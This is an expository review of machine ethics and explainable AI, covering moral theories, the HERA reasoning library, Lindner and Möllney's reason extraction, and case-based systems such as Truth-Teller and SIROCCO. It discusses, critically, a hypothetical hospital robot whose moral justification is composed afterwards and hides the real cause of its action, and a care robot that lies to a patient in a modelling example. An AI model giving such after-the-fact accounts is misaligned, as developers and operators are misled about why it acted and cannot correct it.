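# Explaining machine moral decisions and sharing them between humans and machines

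## Moral decisions by machines and what it means to explain one

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral considerations into how machines choose their actions. The field combines computer science and moral philosophy and has had that name since the early 2000s. Its examples tend to be hospital robots, self-driving cars and programs that advise doctors.

Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, a tutorial for students of artificial intelligence, describes a moral decision as one that takes into account the objectives, preferences and constraints of others, whereas an ordinary decision involves only the agent's own objectives. Both kinds follow the same steps in the model she takes from economics: the agent notices a problem, works out its objectives and preferences, assembles the options and picks one. For example, someone choosing dinner who much prefers meat to tofu can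 still rank the vegan dishes first, because no animal suffers for them. The hard part, for a person or a machine, is knowing where to get this information about others and how much weight to give it.

Engineers protected people from machines long before anyone spoke of machine ethics. *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, gives the example of a bank's cash machine designed so that nobody could easily get into a stranger's account. The designers did all the moral thinking in advance. This works as long as they can foresee the situations the machine will face, but Speith argues that it fails once the machine has to operate in changing surroundings, act on uncertain information, or choose between conflicting courses of action. The machine then needs some representation of moral considerations and a procedure that uses them.

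Researchers call a system of this kind an artificial moral agent, meaning that its designers intend it to take moral considerations into account when it chooses. The term doesn't imply that the system is conscious or responsible. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two pioneers of the field whose work Slavkovik summarises, drew up a scale of moral agency. At the bottom is operational morality, where all the moral significance lies with the people who design and use the machine. A machine with functional morality can make moral decisions without direct instruction, but only in certain circumstances. At the top, full moral agency would require the machine to understand its situation and decide entirely on its own. Speith thinks designers don't need to aim for full moral agency. His goal, which he calls moral alignment, is behaviour that people find morally better than it would otherwise have been,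 even if only slightly. His reason is that companies and hospitals will deploy the machines either way.

### What designers borrow from moral philosophy

Many designers take their idea of right and wrong from one of three families of moral theory. The fundamental concern is the act itself in one family, its consequences in another, and the character of the person who acts in the third. A philosopher in any of these families can still take the other two concerns into account.

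Deontological theories start from duties. The best known is Immanuel Kant's, which holds that people should act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that they could will everyone to follow. Critics say it is too rigid. Someone who hides a Jewish refugee from Nazis has a duty to protect her and a duty not to lie to the men at the door. Speith notes that silence is then the only permissible course. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a more flexible theory with seven prima facie duties, including keeping one's word, avoiding injury, doing good and showing gratitude. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. Ross did not specify how to weigh the duties, a problem that has attracted programmers, including Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built systems that learn the weights from cases.

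A consequentialist judges an act by its consequences. The most familiar consequentialists are utilitarians, who count everyone's interests equally and look for the greatest balance of good over bad. They disagree about whether "good" means pleasure or satisfied preferences, and about whether to assess single acts or general rules. The theory appeals to programmers because it turns a moral choice into the maximisation of a number and always yields an answer, but that answer may be hard to accept. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot with just enough battery to resuscitate the patient in front of it. If it does so, it cannot get back to its charging station and will probably miss other emergencies later, so the calculation can favour leaving. Some ethicists would say that the robot ought to stay,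 and Baum and colleagues add that people who saw it turn away would not come to trust it. They conclude that a machine needs explicit constraints that rule some acts out, as well as a quantity to maximise.

Virtue ethics focuses on the agent's character. A virtue is a stable disposition to act and feel in a certain way, such as honesty or justice, and the right act is roughly what a person with the virtues would do. Aristotle thought that virtue is a balance between two extremes and that people acquire the moral virtues only through practice. A virtue-based approach to machine ethics designs the system around such traits, sometimes by having it learn from a moral exemplar, a person whose admirable conduct it can imitate. Critics object that virtue ethics gives little guidance, because telling people to do what a kind person would do is little help if they are unsure what kindness requires.

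### Programmed, learned and two kinds of hybrid

Once developers pick a moral theory, they still have to decide how to build it into a machine. Researchers usually distinguish top-down from bottom-up techniques. In top-down work, programmers write principles into the system, which then applies them. In bottom-up work, the system learns from examples of right and wrong, or from rewards, without being given a theory in advance. The related case-based approach decides a new case by comparing it with earlier cases whose right answer is agreed, or by applying a principle learned from them.

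According to Slavkovik, programmed principles are easier to check because testers can compare each choice with the theory behind it. But someone has to predict the problems the machine will face and write rules that fit them. With a learning system, nobody has to choose a theory, and the system doesn't get stuck on cases a theory doesn't cover. It may, however, learn something that people do not recognise as moral. Slavkovik gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn from Twitter users how to talk to people. Microsoft withdrew it after it began to post offensive messages. Deciding who supplies the examples is also a moral question.

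In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi found none of the systems built up to then fully convincing and called for hybrid techniques, which combine programmed principles with learning. Typically, programmers fix the structure of the decision procedure and leave some values for the system to learn. Speith cites the Utilibot, Cloos's design for a robot that follows a utilitarian procedure but learns the value of each action from its effects on the user's health. The technique also affects what people can later find out about a decision. Dyoub and colleagues favour inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules, partly because people can read and correct the rules.

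"Hybrid" has a second meaning in this literature. A hybrid human-machine system is one in which people and a machine each do part of the work of reaching a moral decision, regardless of how the machine works internally. A robot that mixes principles with learning may act alone, and a group of doctors may share their decisions with a program that contains only hand-written rules. Slavkovik reproduces a ten-level scale, drawn up by Raja Parasuraman and two co-authors, of how decisions are divided between people and the machine. At one end the system decides everything and can ignore human input, and at the other people make every decision. The levels in between include systems that act unless somebody vetoes the decision in time, systems that act only with a person's approval, and systems that only make suggestions.

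"Human in the loop" can mean that a system requires a person's input either while it learns or before its decision takes effect. A system may require input at only one of these stages.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

An explanation is an account of why the system chose as it did, and a justification is an account of why the choice was right. People, including researchers, often confuse the two. Slavkovik, for example, describes explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, as a search for information that "justifies" an algorithm's choices.

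A slightly altered case from Speith's thesis shows how the moral justification given for a machine's action can differ from what caused the action. A robot in an intensive care unit is near a dying patient and is able to help, but it turns round and leaves, and the onlookers begin to doubt its moral capacities. The robot then reports that its battery would not have lasted long enough to help the patient, so it called the doctor. In the original case the report is accurate, and the onlookers have reason to trust the robot again. Suppose instead that the robot goes to its charger whenever its battery drops below 20 per cent, whoever is in the room, that it sends the doctor a routine message each time it leaves, and that separate software composed the moral argument afterwards.

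The argument still works as a justification, because a robot that cannot finish a rescue ought to fetch someone who can. But a faithful explanation names the factors that produced the decision, and the patient's condition had no influence on what the robot did. The faithful explanation is that the battery was below the 20 per cent threshold, which justifies very little. The difference matters in practice because on another day the battery may be at 19 per cent, which is ample for a short rescue, and the robot will leave again.

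People usually explain their own conduct by giving reasons rather than listing causes. Philosophers call this a reason explanation because it cites the considerations for which someone acted. Speith takes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which Jess went to the hospital because her father was in intensive care. The considerations need not be true. Normative reasons are facts that count for or against an act, while motivating reasons are whatever the person relied on in acting. Someone who eats spinach for the iron, mistakenly believing it is a good source, has a motivating reason that is not a fact. That reason still explains why they ate the spinach, so a reason explanation can be entirely faithful and yet fail as a justification, which is the reverse of the robot's case.

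A program can have motivating reasons in a thin sense if it represents certain considerations and they affect its output. If it has no such representations, a sentence that begins "I did this because" has only the form of a reason explanation. Speith reports that explainability researchers commonly count an explanation as good when it produces understanding in its recipient. That standard is risky by itself, because the altered robot's argument would leave most onlookers feeling that they understood. Speith's own criteria for a good explanation include fidelity as well as comprehensibility, and it is hard to see how an explanation of a moral decision could be good without fidelity.

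### Who asks, and what they need

The right amount of detail depends on who is asking. The person affected by the decision, such as a patient or a rejected loan applicant, may know nothing about computers. According to Speith, such people want to judge whether the decision was correct, or at least defensible, and to learn how to get a better outcome next time. Operators, such as the doctors, judges or loan officers who have to act on the system's output, are usually not technical experts either. They need reasonable expectations of how the system will behave and, when it surprises them, grounds for accepting or rejecting its recommendation. Developers want as much information as possible about the system's inner workings, especially when someone else built it.

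Speith imagines an investigation into why an autonomous car crashed into a wall. Hardware experts check whether its laser sensor could detect the wall. Software experts check the routines for avoiding collisions. An insurance agent relies on a report that the car "thought" the wall was heavy rain. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Speith treats these as descriptions of one system at three levels: its physics, its design, and the beliefs and intentions that people ascribe to it. All three descriptions could be accurate, but the insurance agent could do little with the sensor data. Investigators may also have to distinguish intentional misconduct from genuine malfunction. Baum and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, where even experts struggled to understand what the cars were doing.

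Hospital managers and regulators are also interested, mostly in how a system performs in general. But patients and developers differ most in what they need from an explanation. A good justification may be enough for a patient who only wants to know whether the decision was defensible. It doesn't help a developer repair the system, because the argument it gives had no effect on how the system behaved.

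### Speith's case for explainable machine ethics

Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, argues that machine ethics is worth pursuing and needs explainability to reach its full potential. He grants that the field has risks. Machines may never be moral enough, because they lack consciousness or because no computer can carry out the calculations a moral theory demands, and giving them moral capacities may do harm. He answers many of these objections by aiming only for somewhat better behaviour, which requires neither consciousness nor a complete moral theory. He also names four risks that he thinks explanation can reduce further.

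One problem is corruption. If a machine stores its moral principles explicitly, a hacker can tamper with them and a programmer can get them wrong. Explanations of the machine's inner workings can help developers find the damage. Speith does not dwell on the trade-off this creates. The thesis recommends explicit principles partly because they make explanation easy, but storing them explicitly exposes the machine to the same tampering that explanations would reveal.

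An explanation is also useful when a machine does something morally unacceptable, because it can help identify which part of the machine's moral capacities is defective. It may also show that those capacities worked properly but a broken sensor supplied a false premise, in which case rewriting the machine's principles would be a waste of time.

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. After a crash, suspicion may fall on the person in the car, the manufacturer, a programmer or the body that certified the vehicle. Explanations can help trace the fault. Kevin Baum and three co-authors, including Speith, argued in 2022 that explanations can also enable an operator to judge a system's recommendation competently and so to answer for the result.

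The last of the four is the loss of human agency. People who leave their moral decisions to machines may stop developing the skill to make them. Speith repeats the hope that people might use machines to reach moral solutions as they use calculators to reach mathematical ones. The thesis also contains the worry that moral judgement will decline as mental arithmetic has with the use of calculators. He answers that explanations give people back some control and can teach them which considerations mattered, but he allows that in the more pessimistic scenario they may only slow the decline.

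Speith argues that explanation also strengthens some existing motives for machine ethics, such as fairness. In 2018 it came to light that an Amazon hiring tool discriminated against women although its data contained no direct reference to gender, because word choice and hobbies indicated gender. An explanation that traces what influenced a decision can expose such proxies. Explanation doesn't always increase acceptance, since people who learn that a system follows principles they condemn will accept it less. Speith is content with that because he wants systems to have only the acceptance they deserve. He also identifies new benefits. Explanations may make people more willing to accept machine ethics as an enterprise, and they help developers improve the moral component itself. People may also be morally owed explanations, in which case providing them is already part of machine ethics.

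Speith argues for these benefits but reports no experiment in which developers with explanations found more moral faults or operators made better decisions, and most of his claims are about what explanations can do. His claims also depend on the explanations being faithful, more than he makes explicit. A developer who believed the altered robot's explanation would look for a mistake in its battery estimate and find none. An operator who accepted a recommendation because of an argument that played no part in producing it would be responsible for a decision without having been shown its basis.

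Others reach the same conclusion by considering trust. Dyoub and colleagues hold that even verified ethical behaviour is not enough for justified trust in a machine, and that the machine must also be able to explain its decisions. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that even if a system behaved as well as is logically possible, its use would still be under threat as long as people could not understand its reasons. This seems too strong as a general claim, since patients take medicines whose mechanism is poorly understood on the strength of clinical trials. But a trial needs an agreed measure of success, and people often lack one for moral decisions. Without one, the reasons behind a choice become a much larger part of the evidence for whether to trust the machine.

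### A patient refuses treatment

In a simple case from medical ethics, a care system recommends a treatment to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. Treating the patient by force is not an option, so the system must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try once more to change the patient's mind.

Much depends on facts that vary from patient to patient. Without treatment, one patient may face some discomfort and another may die. The treatment could bring a cure or only a modest improvement. The refusal may also be more or less the patient's own decision. Someone who understands the risks and refuses out of settled religious conviction is in a different position from someone who has misread the list of side effects, is frightened, or is under family pressure to refuse.

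Writers on medical ethics usually describe the duties involved as respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Another conversation might serve all three if the refusal rests on a mistake, but otherwise it may amount to pressure on someone who has already decided. A consequentialist would also consider the distress that repeated persuasion causes, and the chance that the patient stops trusting the system and refuses other care. A virtue ethicist would ask how an honest and compassionate nurse would behave, and when concern becomes badgering. None of these approaches can settle the case without the facts, and even with them reasonable people may disagree.

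The people who want an explanation also differ. The patient may ask why the system keeps raising the subject, while a nurse has to decide whether to step in. If the patient dies untreated, an investigator will want to know why the system stopped raising it. Suppose the system accepted the refusal and displayed the sentence "The patient understood the risks and has the right to decide." That may be an excellent justification, but testing whether it is also the explanation would require changing the facts and running the system again. If the system also accepts the refusal of a patient who has misunderstood the risks, the first patient's understanding did not produce the decision.

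## Explanations drawn from explicit moral principles

If programmers write moral principles into a machine, it can use the same principles to choose an action and to explain the choice. Anyone who claims that precedent cases or virtues explain moral decisions better has to compare them with systems of this kind. One of the most developed is HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots whose principles are written by hand. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gives two reasons for including several principles instead of one. An action that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and when the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human.

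### How HERA judges an action

Someone first has to describe the situation in a form the program can use, called a causal agency model. It lists the available actions and their possible consequences, with equations for what leads to what. It also includes what the agent intends by each action and a numerical value for each action and consequence, negative if bad and positive if good.

In one example, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. In the model, the lie gives Mr Smith a false belief that motivates him to exercise, and exercising makes him healthy. The false belief scores −1 and his health scores +5. His health is the only consequence the robot intends.

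The program treats one thing as a cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. It tests this by switching off the supposed cause in the model and solving the equations again.

A moral principle is a logical formula that is either true or false of the model, and an action is permissible if the formula is true. The utilitarian formula is true if no other option has a higher total score. The doctrine of double effect is more complicated. Philosophers use it to explain why people may accept harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to a good end. HERA turns it into five conditions:

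1. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a cause of a good one.
5. The scores of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

The utilitarian formula permits the lie because the good of Mr Smith's health outweighs the harm of his false belief. Double effect forbids it, even though the robot means well and the total is positive, because the false belief is a bad consequence that causes a good one, his health. The program keeps track of which conditions an action meets, so the team's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can use a stored sentence pattern to tell people that double effect forbids the lie because it would use a bad means.

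These verdicts depend heavily on the test for causes. In another example, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. HERA's version of double effect permits this because the man would have drowned anyway, so throwing him into the sea is not a but-for cause of his death. That accurately describes the computation, but few people would accept it as an explanation of how he died. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but don't use them.

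### Extracting the reasons for a verdict

IMMANUEL's sentence gives the condition that failed but not the facts that made it fail. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) shows how to find those facts. Reciting the whole formula instead would take eight separate statements about what is bad and what causes what, even for a dilemma with two possible deaths.

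Let φ be the formula for the permissibility of an action, written out for a particular situation. Lindner and Möllney define three kinds of reason:

- A sufficient reason is a set of facts that hold in the situation and together guarantee φ, with none to spare. If ψ stands for these facts, then ψ entails φ, and no smaller part of ψ does. Logicians call ψ a prime implicant of φ.
- A necessary reason is a minimal statement ψ that holds in the situation and that φ entails, so that φ would be false if ψ were false. It may take the form "either this or that". Logicians call it a prime implicate.
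- A necessary part of a sufficient reason is a necessary reason whose components all appear in a single sufficient reason. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causes.

For a forbidden action, the program applies the same definitions to "not φ". Lindner and Möllney expect sufficient reasons to show the general pattern behind a verdict and necessary reasons to show what would have to be different for the verdict to change.

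### The refused treatment under two principles

Suppose a care system has to decide whether to try again to persuade a patient who refused treatment. Another conversation would distress the patient but lead to consent, and without treatment the illness will get worse. The designer scores distress at −1 and the worsening illness at −5, and treats neither trying again nor accepting the refusal as good or bad in itself.

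HERA's deontological principle permits any action that is not bad in itself. HERA's do-no-harm principle permits an action a only if it causes no bad consequence, that is, only if Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c) is true for every consequence c. The two principles give opposite verdicts on trying again.

| Principle | Verdict on trying again | Sufficient reason | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Trying again is not bad in itself | The same fact |
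| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Distress is bad and trying again causes it | (1) Distress is bad; (2) trying again causes it |

The do-no-harm reasons are useful to a nurse because they show that the verdict would change if someone could raise the subject without distressing the patient. The deontological reason is much less informative because it doesn't explain why trying again isn't bad. If the designer thought pressing a competent adult is disrespectful and scored the action itself at −1, the deontological verdict would flip. Lindner and Möllney make the same point about their own example, where scoring one action differently reverses the verdict.

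The reasons change if trying again would also destroy the patient's trust, because the distress and the lost trust would each be enough to forbid it. The necessary reasons then become either-or statements, and no part of a sufficient reason is necessary. A nurse who heard only about the distress, and found a way to avoid it, would be surprised that the system still forbade the conversation.

Both principles permit the system to accept the refusal. Under do-no-harm, the reason is that accepting it does not cause the illness to get worse. But this follows from HERA's convention that inaction never causes anything. An investigator looking into the patient's death would need to know about the convention, because that reason would otherwise look like a finding about the patient.

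This model also has no variable for whether the patient understood the risks, so the system could never give that as a reason.

### Choices hidden in a formal verdict

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) examined how much of a formal system's verdict comes from its designer. Their system judges each decision acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined, and they tried it on a military dilemma. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the missile will harm the civilians.

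The utilitarian model gives no verdict until the designers specify how to compare people with property. Once they rank people higher, blocking the missile is acceptable and carrying on is not. Under the deontological model, both decisions are acceptable because the designers classified both as good. The doctrine of double effect rules out blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this result and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

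The designers assumed that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Double effect therefore allows the drone to carry on if the harm need only be proportionate to one of these benefits, but not if it must be proportionate to each. An explanation that simply called the harm "proportionate" would leave out which requirement was applied.

Bonnemains and colleagues argue that formal models make the subjectivity in ethics easier to locate, though they don't claim to have removed it. The drone case supports this, because someone who disagrees with the verdict can point to the ranking, classification or method of comparison they would change.

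### Arguments that both decide and explain

These systems assume that the machine knows the relevant facts, but Baum and colleagues wanted a procedure for a machine that doesn't. Their hospital robot receives requests from patients without knowing how urgent they are, because patients might exaggerate if they could set the priority themselves. The robot must decide from probabilities alone whether to answer a request or recharge.

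The robot constructs an argument for each possible situation and each principle that applies to it. For example, if a request is for resuscitation, a principle about urgent tasks supports answering. The strength of an argument is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and the option's expected utility (how well it is likely to serve the robot's ordinary goals), then picks the option with the highest total. It stores the arguments so that people can use them later to explain the decision.

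Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient needs resuscitation, and the principle about urgent tasks has an importance of 50. There is a 90 per cent chance that the patient only wants water, in which case a principle with an importance of 4 favours saving the robot's battery. Multiplying each probability by the importance gives answering 5 points and recharging 3.6. If the expected utilities are equal, the robot answers, and the explanation is that the patient might have needed resuscitation. If the chance of an emergency were 5 per cent, answering would score 2.5 and recharging 3.8, so the robot would recharge.

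This is hard to reconcile with Baum and colleagues' demand for constraints that rule some acts out. They acknowledge that nobody could verify that such a robot will always attempt a rescue, and they would want firmer guarantees for uses such as lethal weapons. They still maintain that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable, but this is a fairly weak guarantee. The robot picks the option with the highest total, which at least one principle permits in at least one situation that might be the real one, however unlikely.

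Expected utility can also decide the outcome. In one example from Baum and colleagues, an option with 18 points of moral support and a utility of 3 beats an option with 10 of each, by 21 to 20. If the first option's utility fell to 1, it would lose by 19 to 20 despite its much stronger moral support. An explanation that cited only the moral arguments would then be unfaithful. Baum and colleagues leave open how to turn the stored arguments into a usable explanation.

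### A test with human readers

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), Krarup, Lindner and colleagues tested whether people learn from such explanations. They extended Lindner and Möllney's method from single actions to plans, and let users ask why a robot chose one plan rather than another. The system generates a plan that includes the user's suggestion and compares the reasons for the verdicts on the two plans.

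They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. (The group sizes they report add up to 242.) Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. They saw a robot's verdict with a deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm explanation. In three of the six groups, the explanation also covered the alternative of not pulling the lever. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge a different case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge.

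People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than did people who had read either of the other explanations. The principle had a statistically significant overall effect on the predictions (p < 0.0001). Whether the explanation also covered the alternative made no statistically significant difference.

No group saw a verdict without an explanation, so the study can't show directly how much the explanations added. But Krarup and colleagues point out that the deontological and utilitarian groups made different predictions even though both had read that pulling the lever was permissible. This is good evidence that people used the reasons they were given. However, the deontological explanation stated only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. Nobody told the participants that the robot's designers regard pushing a man off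 a bridge as inherently bad, so they probably relied on their own moral views. Readers who don't share the designers' views might predict the robot's behaviour much less well. The participants also only had to make predictions, not find a fault or decide whether to follow the robot's advice.

### What explicit principles leave unexplained

The main strength of HERA's explanations is that they are faithful to the verdict. Lindner and Möllney extract the reasons from the formula that produced it, so the program doesn't generate a separate account that could be wrong. The method is slow, though, and took several minutes on a desktop computer to explain a double-effect verdict on a simple trolley problem.

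Explanations that give a system's actual reasons can help developers find mistakes. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describes a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants in a fire. Its principle allowed an action only if the scores of its consequences added up to more than zero. Turning on the lights scored minus one, and enabling people to see scored either zero or two, depending on the context. When it scored zero, the lights stayed off and nobody could find the way out. A developer who saw the reason for leaving the lights off would know which score to change.

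Developers can also check a machine against explicit principles before anyone uses it. Dennis and her colleagues verified that a program for an unmanned aircraft always selected the least bad plan according to a ranking of ethical concerns. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes extending ethical verification to the whole process of developing an AI system. Such proofs show that a program follows its principles but don't establish whether those principles are right.

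Even with explicit rules, designers can blur the line between explanation and justification. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes rules that respond to a language model's uncertainty and give a rationale in plain language. High uncertainty triggers a warning, which the designers link to the virtue of justice. If the rule tests only the level of uncertainty, the faithful explanation for the warning is that uncertainty was high, and justice is the designers' justification for having the rule.

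None of these explanations can show why the designers chose one principle over another. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, a railway conductor dislikes the do-no-harm verdict, asks again under utilitarianism and carries out the plan that utilitarianism permits. The conductor learns what each principle implies but gets no reason to prefer either, and could keep asking until some principle permitted what they already wanted to do. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that rewards alone favour consequentialism. To avoid tying a machine to a single moral theory, it gives an agent that learns from rewards a module for reasoning about moral reasons, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reason.

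Some explanations also cite the wrong kind of reason. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you is not bad" satisfies the deontological principle, but the friend hopes to hear that the visitor cares about them.

The description of the situation is just as hard to explain. HERA can adjust its scores by observing what people praise and condemn. In a deliberately silly example, a robot is unsure whether to bake a cake or kill three people. After it observes praise for a cake and condemnation of a death, its confidence that baking is permissible on utilitarian grounds rises from 50 to 80 per cent. But an engineer still has to supply the actions and causal links. *ApplE* (2025) offers a shared vocabulary for describing morally relevant situations, which could make such descriptions easier to compare.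 In *Principles2Plan* (2025), people and a language model together turn broad principles into rules for a particular plan, because interpreting the principles is often controversial.

Conflicts between principles raise the same difficulty. Dennis's aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk colliding with a manned aircraft. It turns left because its designers ranked property damage as the least serious of these concerns. That ranking explains the choice, but the program contains no reasons for ordering the concerns that way. Designers who don't want to set such priorities themselves can try to learn them from cases people already agree on.

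## Explanations by comparison with earlier cases

A system can compare each new situation directly with agreed cases, rather than learning a principle from them as programs such as MedEthEx and GenEth do. Moral philosophers call this casuistry. Catholic theologians developed it to help priests judge what they heard in confession, and Blaise Pascal damaged its reputation in the 1650s by mocking Jesuits for using it to excuse almost anything. Medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s. Two of its advocates, Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, had worked for an American commission on research with human subjects. They reported that the commission's members usually agreed about particular cases even when they disagreed about the principles behind them.

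*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a procedure proposed by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The casuist identifies the principles and professional duties that bear on the problem, lists the possible actions, and works out the morally relevant ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, the casuist then finds a paradigm, a real or imagined case in which that action would clearly be justified. Finally, the casuist determines which paradigm the new case most resembles.

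In one settled case, a patient who understands the risks refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the staff accept her decision. In another, a patient refuses treatment because he has misread the list of side effects, and a nurse rightly goes through it with him again. In a new case, a woman understands the risks but refuses treatment because her daughter is pressing her to. Her understanding makes her like the first patient, but her refusal, like the second patient's, is not fully her own. A casuist has to decide which resemblance matters more, and might look for another case to help, such as one in which relatives pushed a patient into an operation.

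Lawyers argue similarly. Common-law courts follow *stare decisis*, the rule that judges should normally decide a case as earlier courts decided similar ones. A lawyer who wants a different result tries to distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a difference that matters. But a legal precedent binds a lower court even if the judge thinks it was a mistake, whereas a moral precedent has force only to the extent that people agree with it. If someone rejects the verdict on the earlier patient, that verdict gives them no reason to accept the one on the new patient.

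### Why precedents might make good explanations

A reason to explain decisions by precedent is that many people already justify their judgments this way. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States, its Board of Ethical Review has produced more than 650 opinions since 1954 on how the profession's code applies to particular circumstances. Engineers can search them by subject or by provision of the code. A machine that cited these opinions would justify its decisions in a form its users know how to read. This argument is more convincing for engineers, lawyers and hospital ethics committees than for patients, most of whom have never seen an ethics opinion.

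Anyone who doubts that a cited case supports the new decision can also read the written opinion, which sets out the facts, the verdict and usually the reasoning. HERA can report that a designer scored a patient's distress at −1, but the score comes without reasons.

People can also dispute the decision in an obvious way, by finding a relevant difference between the cases. A nurse could point out the daughter's pressure without knowing any moral theory or how the software works. Her objection would not change the verdict on the religious patient, so people could correct one decision without reconsidering all the others.

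In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define an abstract principle so that a program can deduce verdicts from it, which is a reason to doubt that principles alone are enough. But when experts explain their conclusions in actual cases, they often tie principles to specific facts. McLaren calls these accumulated links an extensional definition, one that explains a term through its instances. HERA can deduce its verdicts only because an engineer has already decided how to describe the situation in its terms, a kind of decision that McLaren's experts make case by case.

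In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky appealed to precedent for a different reason. They wrote that a legal system that follows precedent lets people plan, because people need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it. This was their answer to engineers who may wonder why anyone would tie future decisions to past ones when technology keeps improving. They thought that algorithms which take over social functions should also be predictable, so that people can plan. They also preferred decision trees, which sort cases through a series of explicit questions, to neural networks, because an auditor can inspect a tree for signs of discrimination.

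This argument supports transparent and consistent systems in general. It supports casuistry less than it seems to, because a decision tree can be transparent and consistent without citing any precedent. A program that looks up similar cases may also become less predictable whenever somebody adds cases to its collection.

### Truth-Teller: comparing two dilemmas

McLaren and Ashley built Truth-Teller at the University of Pittsburgh to compare pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. Someone first has to turn each story into a structured description of the people involved, their relationships, the truth-teller's options and the reasons for each option. The program has a catalogue of about 80 relationships, with broader types such as high-trust and authority relations. It also has a hierarchy of reasons under four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. For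 each reason, the program records how critical it is, whether it is altruistic and whether a principle supports it.

In one comparison, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. The client has a right to know, but silence would protect Victor's fee and professional standing. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore it. The rules of the game and the example he sets are reasons to disclose the problem, but silence would keep his team's advantage and spare Sammie some distress.

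The program starts by aligning the two descriptions. Nothing in Victor's case corresponds to setting an example for children, so it marks that reason as a difference. The client's right to know and the rules of the game are different reasons, but both come under fairness, so the program matches them at that level. It then applies rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken each reason. For example, it strengthens the client's right to know because people expect a high degree of trust and duty from a professional adviser. Next, it selects the similarities and differences that would support an argument that one person has the stronger case for honesty, or that the cases are barely comparable. Finally, it turns the selection into prose for a reader with no technical background.

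The output for Victor and Terry contains arguments both ways. Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth because of his duty to his client. But one could argue that Terry does, because children may learn from his example and his team's advantage is probably small. Terry's reasons are also wholly principled and altruistic, whereas Victor might tell the truth partly to win goodwill that would benefit him later.

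That last argument is weak because it confuses the quality of a person's motives with the strength of the reasons for the act. Victor's hope of future business may make his honesty less admirable, but his client's right to know is just as strong whether or not Victor gains from being honest. A reader can at least see the mistake, because the output includes the comparison behind it.

Five professional ethicists scored Truth-Teller's comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases. On a ten-point scale, the comparisons averaged roughly 6 for reasonableness and for sensitivity to context, and roughly 5 for sophistication. Two comparisons written by people averaged around 8. The program's scores are respectable for 1995, but the ethicists were grading the comparisons as moral reasoning, not testing whether a reader could use one to predict or challenge a decision. Truth-Teller composes its text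 from the alignments and adjustments it has made, so the text is faithful to the comparison, but the program never decides what Victor or Terry should do.

### SIROCCO: finding the relevant opinions

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves opinions of the NSPE board and provisions of its code that may be relevant. McLaren and Ashley (1999) designed a limited language for describing the cases and a web tool meant to help people describe them consistently. A description is mainly a chronological list of simple statements about who did what, and it marks the conduct whose ethics is in question.

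SIROCCO first quickly compares the facts in the new case with those in every stored case and ranks the results. It then tries to match the people and events in the best candidates to those in the new case. It takes the order of events into account, because warning people about a fault before an accident is ethically very different from admitting to it afterwards. Finally, it uses the links that the board drew between provisions and facts in the matched cases to suggest which provisions apply to the new one.

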